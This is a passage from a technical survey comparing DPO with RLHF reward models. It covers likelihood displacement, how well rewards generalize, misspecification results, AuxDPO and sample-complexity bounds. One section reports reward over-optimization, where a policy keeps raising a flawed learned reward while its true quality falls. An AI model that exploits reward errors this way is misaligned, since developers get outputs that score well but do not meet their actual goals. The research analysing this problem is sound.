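Song and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in features the policy shares, and that the data cover those features. Under these conditions, moving probability to y3 is correct. Razin and colleagues analyze which way gradient descent moves the probabilities, without assuming that the reward continues to rise in that direction. Whether the move is correct then depends on a reward that the comparisons never measured. The recorded labels are the same whether or not it is correct, so the DPO loss cannot distinguish the two cases. New labels on pairs drawn from the trained policy could, because about half of those pairs would compare y3 with another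 response.

### Displacement in longer responses

For responses of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which comparisons cause displacement. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden representations at each position of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖².

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The score was computed for every pair in UltraFeedback, a large dataset of chat comparisons, and models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the group's score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. Training on pairs with low scores made the preferred responses more likely. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits that separate the responses and the inner product of their final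 representations, did not predict whether the preferred responses would lose probability.

The most worrying result is that DPO training meant to make a model refuse unsafe prompts can make it refuse them less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model they were about to train, and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. For more than 70 percent of prompts, both responses were refusals, so they used a reward model to pick the preferred one. DPO then reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

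The data came from the starting policy, so a mismatch between the dataset and π_ref cannot explain the drop. Most labels compared one refusal with another and contained no information about whether refusing was better than complying. Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. DPO on human-labeled responses from a range of other models caused no displacement either. In this case, the other models' responses, which were less alike, were more useful than the model's own.

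Displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary use. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, which suggests that the displaced probability often moves to acceptable responses.

### How well each kind of reward ranks new responses

Two-stage RLHF also has to assign values to responses outside the data, but it does so with a separate reward model, whose output researchers call an explicit reward. If that model generalizes better than DPO's implicit reward, RLHF could produce a better policy from the same comparisons.

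Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested this with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained explicit and implicit rewards on one preference dataset and measured how often each ranked the preferred response higher in that dataset and in five others. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52 percent of experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in more than 90 percent on the other datasets. They report that the implicit reward's accuracy fell by a mean of 3 percent and a maximum of 7 percent when the dataset changed.

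Changing the dataset alters both the prompts and the responses, so they also varied each separately. To vary the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To vary the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had Llama-3-8B models write the answers and GPT-4 judge them. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests.

The difference also affected the policies. Lin and colleagues started with a Gemma-2B model trained with DPO and ran two more rounds of training, in which a reward trained on the original comparisons labeled the model's new responses. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1 to 13.9 percent with the explicit reward and to 11.1 percent with the implicit one. Neither reward used new human judgments, so the explicit reward's advantage came from generalizing better from the original ones.

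A later study, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), finds a less uniform advantage. They trained both kinds of reward on six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and distinguished changes in wording from changes in subject. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, they changed the wording by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, and they used math and code problems as the new subjects.

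| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Reworded or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (math) | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (math) | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (math) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

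The explicit reward generalizes much better to new wording. When models trained on chat are tested on math and code, however, the implicit reward is ten points more accurate. Lin and colleagues did not test code or reasoning, which may be why they found a more consistent advantage for explicit rewards. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, they found almost no difference between the two rewards, but the later study found a gap of more than ten points on UltraFeedback.

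### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each reward uses the hidden representation. An explicit reward is u·h(x, y), where h(x, y) represents the whole response and u is a learned vector. With the representations fixed, training on one comparison changes the reward of another response in proportion to the inner product of its representation with h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l). After pretraining, responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the preferred response also gains reward, even if it shares no words with the original.

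An implicit reward is a sum of token log-probabilities relative to π_ref, so it depends on which tokens a response contains. Suppose a model answers in one word and initially gives "agree" a probability of 0.5, "concur" 0.3, "disagree" 0.1 and "object" 0.1. It is then trained to prefer "agree" to "disagree", and only the vectors W_z can change. If training doubles the unnormalized probability of "agree" and halves that of "disagree", the four probabilities become about 0.690, 0.207, 0.034 and 0.069. With β = 1, the implicit rewards of "concur" and "object" are both ln(1/1.45) ≈ −0.37. Training has lowered the reward of "concur" even though it means the same as "agree", and has given the model no preference between "concur" and "object".

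Razin and colleagues prove that when every response is a single token and the representations stay fixed, an implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50 percent on pairs of tokens absent from training. This is the tabular case with tokens in place of responses. An explicit reward can rank the same pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones in the same direction as in the training data.

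For longer responses, the implicit reward can be less accurate than chance. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, trained models to prefer agreement, and then tested them on paraphrases. Both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 percent of the time. These experiments updated all the parameters, so holding the representations fixed did not cause the effect. According to the general formula for longer responses, training can lower the implicit reward of a response that resembles the preferred one in meaning but uses different tokens, and raise the implicit reward of one that resembles the rejected response.

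Another proposed explanation is that DPO has a harder task because its model must generate good responses as well as recognize them. However, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, a model that initially found a correct answer once in a trillion attempts might then find one at most about once in 45 million.

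They tested this on a problem that is easy to check but hard to solve, finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward ranked the correct route higher in 99.3 percent of test pairs, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit reward, but the model it was computed from generated no correct routes. The difficulty of generating correct responses therefore does not explain the implicit reward's lower accuracy elsewhere. That difficulty could still explain differences between the trained policies, as Swamy and colleagues argue using separate tests of reward accuracy.

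### Using a reward model beyond the labeled data

A reward model that generalizes can score responses and prompts that have no labels. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, tested how much this helps in small simulated problems. They compared DPO with two versions of reward-model training, one that used only the prompts in the preference data and one that also used new, unlabeled prompts. They measured how far each policy's expected reward fell below the best possible.

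The simplest problem had four possible responses, 20 comparisons and 200 additional prompts, and both the reward and the policy were linear in the same two features. In another version, the policy used different features from the reward model. A third problem used neural networks, ten possible responses, 50 comparisons and up to 500 additional prompts.

| Problem | DPO | Reward model, same prompts | Reward model, with new prompts |
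|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

The equivalence theorems suggest that the small differences in the first row must come from incomplete optimization. In that row, the reward and policy share the same features. For any reward that is linear in these features, the policy class contains the exact optimum at every prompt, and the DPO loss fits the same set of rewards to the same labels. All three methods would therefore return the same policy if optimized exactly. Li and colleagues instead interpret the row as evidence that data outside the comparisons helps even when the features are shared.

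The other rows do not have this problem, because the policy may be unable to reproduce what the reward model has learned. A policy with the wrong features has to compromise between prompts, and training on more prompts improves the overall compromise. In the linear problem, nearly all the improvement comes from scoring every possible response to the original prompts. In the neural problem, the new prompts also help considerably, and doubling the number of prompts already reduces the shortfall to 0.197.

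Li and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the error of each method. The bound for DPO has an additional term because DPO estimates an average over responses from only the two in each pair. Since these are only upper bounds, the additional term does not prove that DPO does worse. All of the bounds also include the reward model's largest error, which more unlabeled data does not reduce.

### Explicit reward models also fail outside their data

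In tests by Razin and colleagues, the explicit reward's accuracy fell from 75 percent on familiar chat responses to 67 percent on reworded ones. After training on math, it ranked chat and code responses about as accurately as chance. An explicit reward may therefore be inaccurate on responses far from its data, even if it generalizes better than an implicit one.

Policy training makes such reward errors more harmful. Lin and colleagues call the result over-optimization, in which the policy keeps increasing its learned reward while the gap between that reward and the true one grows. In their experiment with explicit rewards, the first round of new training raised the win rate by 3.5 points and the second by only 0.3, but they did not test whether reward errors caused the smaller gain.

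Accuracy on ordinary pairs can hide this weakness. Suppose a reward model ranks all responses correctly, except that it gives the highest score to a bad kind of response that the policy produces once in 100 times. It would still rank about 98 percent of random pairs correctly. But if a developer samples 25 responses to each prompt and trains on the one with the highest score, as in some versions of online DPO, that response will be a bad one for about 22 percent of prompts. With 100 samples, it will be a bad one for about 63 percent.

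## When the reward model or the policy cannot represent the truth

More data can correct a reward model or a policy that has generalized badly, but only if the network can represent the right answer. A reward class is misspecified when it does not contain the true reward, and a policy class when it does not contain the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues study which method produces the better policy under misspecification, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, as in their equality results.

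### Which premises favor which method

| True reward in the reward class? | Optimal policy in the policy class? | Result for J | Proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF = DPO = the optimum | 1 |
| Yes | No | RLHF ≥ DPO and RLHF ≥ online DPO, sometimes strictly | 3, 4 |
| No | Yes | DPO ≥ RLHF, sometimes strictly | 5 |
| No | No, and the classes are isomorphic | RLHF = DPO, and online DPO can beat both | 6, 7 |
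| No | No, and the policy class is larger | Either can win | 8 |
| No | No, and the reward class is larger | Either can win | 9 |

In the last two rows, the larger class can express every reward that the other can, and more. The rewards a policy class can express are the implicit rewards of its policies. The proposition numbers follow the version published at ICML 2026.

Either method can therefore be proved better than the other, depending on the assumptions. RLHF has the advantage when the reward model can represent the truth and the policy cannot, and DPO has it in the reverse case.

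Both inequalities follow almost directly from the definitions. If the reward model learns r* exactly, the second stage of RLHF picks the policy with the highest J in the class, so no method restricted to that class can achieve a higher J. If the policy class contains π*, DPO finds it, and no policy has a higher J. Most of the work is in showing that the inequalities can be strict.

### Why the best fit is not the best policy

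The counterexample for Proposition 3 has three responses and a uniform reference policy. The true reward is 1 for y1 and y2 and 0 for y3. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of y1 relative to y3 therefore lowers the probability of y2 relative to y3 by the same factor, so no value of θ makes both y1 and y2 more likely than y3.

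DPO has to fit three equally common kinds of comparison. Labelers split evenly between y1 and y2, which favors θ = 0. They prefer y1 to y3 about 73 percent of the time, which favors a positive θ, and prefer y2 to y3 just as often, which favors a negative θ. The last two effects cancel at θ = 0, so DPO returns the reference policy. Making the reward gap larger or β smaller does not change this.

Two-stage RLHF with an unrestricted reward model learns that y1 and y2 are equally good and that y3 is worse. It then picks the policy in the class with the highest J. With β = 0.1, the best choice is θ ≈ 10, which almost always generates y1 and almost never y2. By symmetry, θ ≈ −10 does equally well, with y1 and y2 swapped.

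| Policy, with β = 0.1 | y1 | y2 | y3 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (θ = 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| θ = 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.729 |
| RLHF (θ ≈ 10) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.890 |
| Optimal policy, outside the class | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.959 |

The RLHF policy predicts preferences poorly because its implicit reward ranks y2 below y3. This error barely lowers J, since the policy rarely generates either response, but the DPO loss penalizes it every time y2 and y3 are compared in the data. In this example, DPO returns the policy with the lowest J in the class.

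The gap between the two methods depends on a weak penalty. Once β is at least a third of the reward gap, the reference policy is the best in the class and the methods agree. The gap also depends on exact optimization, because J is flat at θ = 0. Reinforcement learning that starts from π_ref has no initial gradient and would rely on sampling noise to leave that point.

Proposition 5 uses the same example but restricts the reward model instead of the policy. The reward model must place y3's reward halfway between those of y1 and y2, and the policy can be any distribution. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, for the same reason that DPO chose θ = 0 before. Because the rewards are equal, RLHF returns π_ref, with J = 0.667, while DPO reaches the optimal policy, with J = 0.959.

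### Why new samples sometimes fail to help

Shi and colleagues derive an identity that explains what online sampling can fix. Draw a pair of responses from the current policy, and let Δ* be their difference in true reward and Δ̂ their difference in implicit reward. Then J has the same gradient as

−(1/(4β)) E[(Δ* − Δ̂)²],

where the gradient treats the sampled pairs as fixed. To improve J, a policy should therefore reduce its squared errors in reward differences on pairs that it would write itself.

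Offline DPO departs from this in two ways. Its pairs come from a fixed distribution, and its loss measures errors in choice probabilities instead of rewards. Sampling from the current policy corrects the choice of pairs but not the scale of the errors. The PILAF sampling scheme is designed to correct both by drawing pairs more often when their implicit rewards are far apart, where the logistic curve is flat. With PILAF, the gradient of online DPO approximates the gradient of J. The approximation is good only if the implicit reward is already close to the true one, and the bound on the approximation error grows exponentially with the range of the reward.

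Proposition 4 relies on this weakness. Its example keeps the three responses and the one-parameter policy but sets β = 1, raises the reward of y1 and y2 to 12, and limits θ to the range from −2 to 2. RLHF reaches θ = 2 or −2, with a J of 9.93. Offline DPO and online DPO with PILAF both return the reference policy, with a J of 8.

At θ = 1, the implicit reward puts y1 ahead of y2 by 2, though their true rewards are equal, and ahead of y3 by only 1, though the true lead is 12. The errors are 2 and 11, so J gives the y1–y3 error far more weight. On the probability scale, the errors shrink to 0.38 and 0.27, and PILAF's correction turns them into about 3.6 and 1.4. The y1–y3 error now counts for less than the y1–y2 error, and training moves θ back to zero, toward π_ref.

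New samples do help in Proposition 7, where the reward and policy classes are isomorphic and neither contains the truth. The setup is the same except that the true rewards are 24, 12 and 0, and the reward model is limited to the implicit rewards of the policy class. RLHF and offline DPO both return about (0.592, 0.130, 0.278), with a J of 15.6. Online DPO that draws both responses from the current policy reaches (0.867, 0.016, 0.117) and a J of 20.3.

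The difference comes from comparisons between y2 and y3. Labelers nearly always prefer y2, but a policy in this class can rank y2 above y3 only by lowering y1. These comparisons make up a third of the pairs of different responses drawn from π_ref. Their share falls to 1.6 percent by the end of online DPO, as the policy moves toward y1. A reward model refitted to the same new comparisons would improve in the same way, so this result supports collecting fresh labels on current samples rather than DPO itself.

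### When one misspecified class is larger

A larger class can fit the comparisons better and still lead to a worse policy. One example for Proposition 8 again uses rewards of 1, 1 and 0 with β = 0.1. The reward model can express only one function, with rewards of 0.1, −0.1 and 0. This function wrongly ranks y3 above y2 and fits the comparisons worse than the constant reward that DPO learns. Yet its error happens to lead RLHF to a better policy, the one with θ = 1, which has a J of 0.729 compared with 0.667 for DPO.

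The example in which a larger reward class hurts RLHF is much weaker in practice. It restricts the policy to θ ≥ 10 and expands the reward class with a function that doubles the true reward gap. RLHF picks that function because it fits better than anything in the smaller class, and moves to θ ≈ 20, while DPO stays at 10. The loss in J is strict, as the proposition requires, but only about 0.000005.

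Shi and colleagues conclude from these cases that, in general, the method with the better reward should produce the better policy, because each method returns the policy in the class that is optimal for the reward it has learned. The identity for J shows that a "better" reward here must have small errors in reward differences on the responses that the resulting policy generates. The example for Proposition 8 shows that this measure can disagree with accuracy on recorded comparisons.

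### Why the policy may have the harder job

The constraint in these examples is artificial, but language models have a real reason to resemble the second row of the first table. A language model must express its policy one token at a time. Shi and colleagues adapt a formula from *From r to Q* (2024) for the probabilities that the optimal policy gives each next token y_t after the text so far:

π*(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) exp(q*(y_t | x, y_<t)/β).

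If y_t ends the response, q* is the reward r* of the whole response. Otherwise,

q*(y_t | x, y_<t) = β log E_s[ exp(q*(s | x, y_≤t)/β) ],

where s is the next token, drawn from π_ref. Working backward from the end, each q* is a soft average of the rewards that π_ref would go on to earn, tilted toward the best ones.

For example, suppose a two-token response has reward 1 if the second token is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the first token. π_ref gets the second token right 90 percent of the time after "First" but only 10 percent of the time after "Well". With β = 0.1, q* is 0.989 for "First" and 0.770 for "Well", so the optimal policy multiplies π_ref's odds of "First" over "Well" by about nine.

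A reward model for this task only has to check the last token. The policy has to set the probability of each opening based partly on how likely π_ref is to get a high reward after it. If the reward were the same but π_ref were equally likely to get a high reward after both openings, the optimal policy would keep π_ref's odds between them. The policy's target therefore depends on the reference model as well as the reward.

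The policy must also fit this part of the target. *From r to Q* proves that, in token-by-token generation, every assignment of rewards to tokens has its own optimal value function, from which the rewards can be recovered. A policy with the wrong values therefore represents a different reward.

Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, which would explain why developers can often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. The argument is plausible, but it does not prove that large language models are misspecified in this way. Training starts from π_ref, whose hidden representations may already contain much of the information about how its text will continue. A reward that depends on subtle facts about the whole response could also be too hard for a small reward model to represent, and the developer's situation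 would then match the third row or one of the last three.

### How the choice of pairs changes DPO's answer

Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO under misspecification as a projection. Let n(y, y′) be the number of comparisons between two responses, p*(y, y′) the true probability that y wins, and p_r(y, y′) the probability that a reward r predicts. With p* known exactly, DPO picks the implicit reward that minimizes

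Σ n(y, y′) KL( p*(y, y′) ‖ p_r(y, y′) ).

If some implicit reward matches every p*, the sum is zero at that reward and the counts do not matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which errors DPO makes, and more data in the same proportions will not correct them.

Their example of DPO failing despite global coverage uses the one-parameter policy and uniform reference from above, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. y2 has the highest reward, so θ should be negative. The table gives the exact DPO solution for β = 1 when nearly all comparisons involve one pair.

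| Most common comparison | y1 | y2 | y3 | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 and y3 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| y1 and y2 | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| y2 and y3 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| All three equally | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Best policy in the class | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

The reference policy's average reward and J are both 2. When y1 and y3 dominate the data, DPO correctly learns that y1 is better than y3, but it can express this only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of the best response. The policy ends up worse than before training. This is more severe than likelihood displacement because y2 also becomes less likely relative to y1, even though labelers prefer y2.

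Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with two-stage RLHF, which can never reduce the average reward below the reference policy's if it has learned the reward accurately. The reference policy's KL penalty is zero, so any policy with at least as high a J must also have at least as high an average reward.

That comparison assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. If it could represent only DPO's implicit rewards, fitting it to the same counts would give the same projection, and RLHF would return the same bad policy. Any misspecified model fitted by maximum likelihood is sensitive to data frequencies, and this affects DPO whenever the policy class is less expressive than the reward model class.

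The reversal also requires an unusual dataset, in which some pairs are more common than others. The paper's setup draws both responses from π_ref, which is uniform in the example, so all three pairs should be equally common, and DPO would then raise the probability of y2. However, public datasets built from other models' responses can have very uneven counts.

### A remedy that adds offsets to the implicit reward

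AuxDPO, the remedy of Gopalan and colleagues, uses the fact that many rewards lead RLHF to the same best policy when the policy class is restricted. In the example, small changes to θ shift probability between y1 and y2 and leave y3 almost unchanged. So adding the same amount to the rewards of y1 and y2, or any amount to the reward of y3, makes no difference near π_ref.

AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each recorded response in the DPO loss. It allows only offsets that would not change the best policy near π_ref. The true rewards (2, 3, 1) are then the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and offsets of (2.5, 2.5, 1). This sum fits every comparison exactly, so the counts no longer affect the result.

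Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO reaches the RLHF policy up to a small error when β is large enough to keep the policy close to π_ref. With β = 1 in the example, AuxDPO returns θ = −0.5, while the best value is about −1. It still avoids the reversal, and its J of 2.12 is close to the best possible 2.15. Developers usually choose a much smaller β, which the theorem does not cover.

One test of AuxDPO used Llama-3.1-8B and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Before preference training, the model answered 25.4 percent correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, it reached 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions instead gave 46.6 percent with DPO and 52.0 percent with AuxDPO.

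These gains are large, but it is unclear whether they come from correcting misspecification. The models have far more parameters than the dataset has responses. If the gradients of the recorded responses are linearly independent, only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The implementation for large models replaces the constraint with a penalty on each batch and keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. The experiments also did not include two-stage RLHF, so they cannot show that AuxDPO moves toward the RLHF solution. The runs that trained only the last block or a small adapter fit the theory better, since they had few trainable parameters and AuxDPO had a clear advantage.

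### Weakening each side in a language model

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. They used an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward, which let them compute true preferences for any new pair of responses.

They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its output layer and last block. The strong reward model was the true reward, and the strong policy was the same network as the weak one with every layer trainable. They trained on 10,000 prompts, with three random seeds for each setting.

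| Reward model | Policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | RLHF |
| Weak | Strong | Online DPO |
| Weak | Weak | Online DPO |

The results match the predictions, including the last row, where Shi and colleagues attribute RLHF's worse performance to a reward model that was weaker than the policy. However, the "DPO" in these runs was online DPO, which used the true reward to compute preferences on the current policy's samples. In the second and third rows, it therefore had better labels than RLHF, which relied on the weakened reward model. Proposition 5 concerns offline DPO, which learns from the same comparisons as RLHF, so the second row does not test it directly.

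The first row is a fairer comparison, because both methods had access to the true reward. But the cause of the gap is still uncertain. In a separate test with a fully trainable policy, the true reward was multiplied by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF did clearly better than online DPO as the scale grew. Large rewards make online DPO's gradient a poorer approximation to that of J, which could also explain some of RLHF's lead with a frozen policy. It is also impossible to check whether the fully trainable network can represent the optimal policy.

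The RLHF runs minimized the squared difference between the reward gap and the implicit reward gap on pairs from the current policy, rather than using PPO. By the identity for J, minimizing this loss moves the policy in the same direction as optimizing J for whichever reward the run uses, so it is a sound substitute for an exact optimizer. It leaves out the critic, the clipping and the instability of the PPO runs that developers compare with DPO. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power restricted them to small models, and they did not tune the training settings extensively.

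## Whether a separate reward model needs fewer labels

The misspecification results assume unlimited labeled comparisons. With limited labels, training may miss the right answer even when the network can represent it, and one method may need more labels than the other to get close.

### When the reward and the policy share one parameter

In the simplest model, DPO and a separate reward model need the same number of labels. Each response y has d numerical features, ψ(y), and its true reward is r*(y) = β θ*·ψ(y), where the weights θ* are unknown. The reward model is β θ·ψ(y), and the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(θ·ψ(y)). The policy's implicit reward is then β θ·ψ(y) minus a constant, which cancels in every comparison. DPO and reward-model training therefore minimize the same loss over the same θ, and Shi and colleagues conclude that their sample complexity is equal. Adding the same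 penalty on θ to both losses would not change this.

The methods can differ only if the policy's weights have to represent something other than the reward. This can happen in a language model because it assigns probabilities one token at a time.

### A two-token task

Shi and colleagues construct a task in which every response has two tokens, a and b. The reward is

r*(a, b) = β [ s·ψ(a) + ψ₁(a, b) ],

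where s is sparse, meaning that only k of its d entries are nonzero, and ψ₁(a, b) is the first feature of the pair. They define this feature as

ψ₁(a, b) = ψ₁(b) + g·ψ(a),

where g is dense, with nonzero values in most of its d entries.

The reward model scores the whole response. The pair's features already contain g·ψ(a), so the model only has to learn s. When the policy chooses the second token, g·ψ(a) is the same for every option, so the softmax cancels it. But the term still affects the reward of the whole response, so the policy has to account for it when choosing a, and its ideal weights for the first token are s + g. If d = 1,000 and k = 10, the reward model has to find 10 nonzero weights, while the policy has to estimate about 1,000.

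The same thing happens in the formula for q*, where the value of a token includes the rewards likely to follow it. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss of sparsity to the way this value mixes the reward with π_ref. In their construction, however, the second token has the same distribution under π_ref after every first token, so the dense part comes entirely from how they define the features.

They measure error on the recorded pairs, as the average squared difference between the estimated and true reward gaps. With n comparisons, their Theorem 10 gives

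reward model: at most of order √(k log d / n),

DPO: at least of order d/n.

Both methods receive the correct weights for the second token in advance. The reward model also uses an L1-regularized estimator, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and so drives many weights to exactly zero.

Developers don't normally train reward models with this penalty. Without it, the best general bound that Shi and colleagues cite for the reward model is also of order d/n, so no proved advantage remains. The same penalty wouldn't help DPO, because its target, s + g, is not sparse.

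A DPO learner could avoid the problem by reading g from the pair features and penalizing the distance between its weights and g. It would then have only the k entries of s to find. In their proof, Shi and colleagues rewrite the reward model's penalty as the same kind of distance from known weights. They state the lower bound for any DPO estimator, but it applies only to those that treat s + g as completely unknown. For a real language model, the equivalent of g would be the value of every possible continuation, which nobody can compute exactly.

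### How many labels separate the two bounds

The two bounds fall at different rates as n grows. The reward model's bound is lower when

√(k log d / n) < d/n, or n < d²/(k log d).

Theorem 10 also requires n to be at least of order d. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and the unknown constants set to one, the advantage therefore holds from about 1,000 to 14,500 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Upper bound for the reward model | Lower bound for DPO |
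|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.263 | 1.000 |
| 5,000 | 0.118 | 0.200 |
| 14,500 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 100,000 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

The range of comparison counts where the theorem shows that the reward model is better depends heavily on the sparsity k. With k = 100, the range ends at about 1,450 comparisons, and above k ≈ 145 it doesn't exist. At 100,000 comparisons, the theorem no longer shows which method is better. The reward model may still be better there, because its actual error may be far below its upper bound and DPO's may be far above its lower bound.

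Even this range is optimistic. The requirement on n involves a quantity that is large when the recorded pairs hardly differ in some combination of features. If every feature vector has length at most L, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality makes this quantity at least d²/(4L²), which is 250,000 for d = 1,000 and L = 1. Shi and colleagues assume that it is of order d, which is possible only if L grows like √d. The constant in the reward model's bound, which they treat as fixed, can then grow exponentially with √d.

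Most of the dependence on n comes from the particular bound they use, which is from *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025). That paper also proves a faster rate of k log d / n for the same kind of estimator under a restricted eigenvalue condition, which roughly means that the recorded pairs vary enough for the learner to tell small groups of features apart. Under this condition both errors fall like 1/n, and with d = 1,000 and k = 10 the reward model's bound is about 14 times lower than DPO's at any n large enough for both results to apply.

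No estimator can achieve a worst-case error below order k log(d/k) / n. Yao and colleagues prove that fitting every set of k features and keeping the best would achieve this rate. For 10 features out of 1,000, this would take about 2.6 × 10²³ fits, so they use the L1 penalty as a practical substitute.

Shi and colleagues also compare the resulting policies. Their Theorem 11 shows that RLHF's shortfall in J is at most of order (k log d / n)^(1/4) and DPO's is at least of order d/n, apart from factors that depend on the data. Ignoring those factors, the range in the example shrinks to between 1,000 and 2,400 comparisons. The fourth root is probably too pessimistic, because J is flat near its optimum. A bound based on the squared reward error would restore the wider range.

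### Sparse and ordinary reward models in practice

Yao and colleagues tested the L1 penalty on reward models for real preference data. They first trained only the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 features, and the penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3 percent. With 3,200 comparisons from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, the trained layer used 154 features, or about 7.5 percent. If the true reward depended on that many features, Theorem 10 would no longer favor the reward model beyond about 3,600 comparisons, and the full dataset has 76,300.

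The number of selected features does not measure k. With 800 comparisons, about 4.5 percent of the features were selected, partly because Yao and colleagues weakened the penalty as the data grew. When they trained the whole network instead of only the last layer, the penalty improved accuracy by just 0.9 percent.

Shi and colleagues compared reward learning with DPO, using GPT-2-large and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. One set of labels recorded which answer was better overall, and the other recorded which was safer. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, and every run reached at least 85 percent accuracy on its training data. As the number of comparisons fell, the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both sets of labels.

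This result fits their conclusion but does not test the mechanism in Theorem 10. They describe no L1 penalty on the reward model, and nobody knows whether the true reward is sparse in this network's features. The experiment also compares rewards, not the policies trained from them. The reward model trained on 9,000 safety comparisons made six passes over its data instead of the usual three.

### Bounds based on the size of each class

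*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the methods without assuming sparsity. It assumes that the reward is linear in d_R features, that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in d_P features up to a constant for each prompt, and that the policy's features can express every reward in the reward class. It measures performance by how far the learned policy's raw expected reward falls below that of the best possible policy, so the KL penalty adds to this gap for both methods.

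Apart from that cost and factors for coverage, the shortfalls are of order

two-stage RLHF: √(d_R / n),

DPO: d_P / (βn).

The RLHF bound is smaller when n < d_P²/(β² d_R). The table sets all other constants to one.

| Reward features | Policy features | β | RLHF has the smaller bound below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 comparisons |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 comparisons |
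| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 comparisons |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 comparisons |

Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better than DPO when data are scarce or the reward has far fewer features than the policy. They expect DPO to do better when data are plentiful and the reward and policy have equal dimensions.

This last conclusion conflicts with the shared-parameter case. If the reward and policy use the same features, both methods fit the same θ and return the same policy, apart from any limits on the size of the weights. The two bounds differ because the proofs bound the loss from a reward error differently. A typical reward error has size δ ≈ √(d/n). The resulting loss in J is at most about 2δ, and when δ is small compared with β, it is of order δ²/β, or d/(βn). Nika and colleagues use the first estimate for RLHF and the second for DPO, but with shared features both estimates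 apply to both methods.

Ignoring the shortfall that the KL penalty causes also makes DPO's rate look better than it is. The theorem behind RLHF's lower bound limits the raw reward that any method can achieve from the data, so it applies to DPO too. Nika and colleagues find that the best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n), which balances the shortfall from the penalty against the statistical error. DPO's total shortfall is then also of order √(d_P/n), and as n grows, both methods improve at the same rate.

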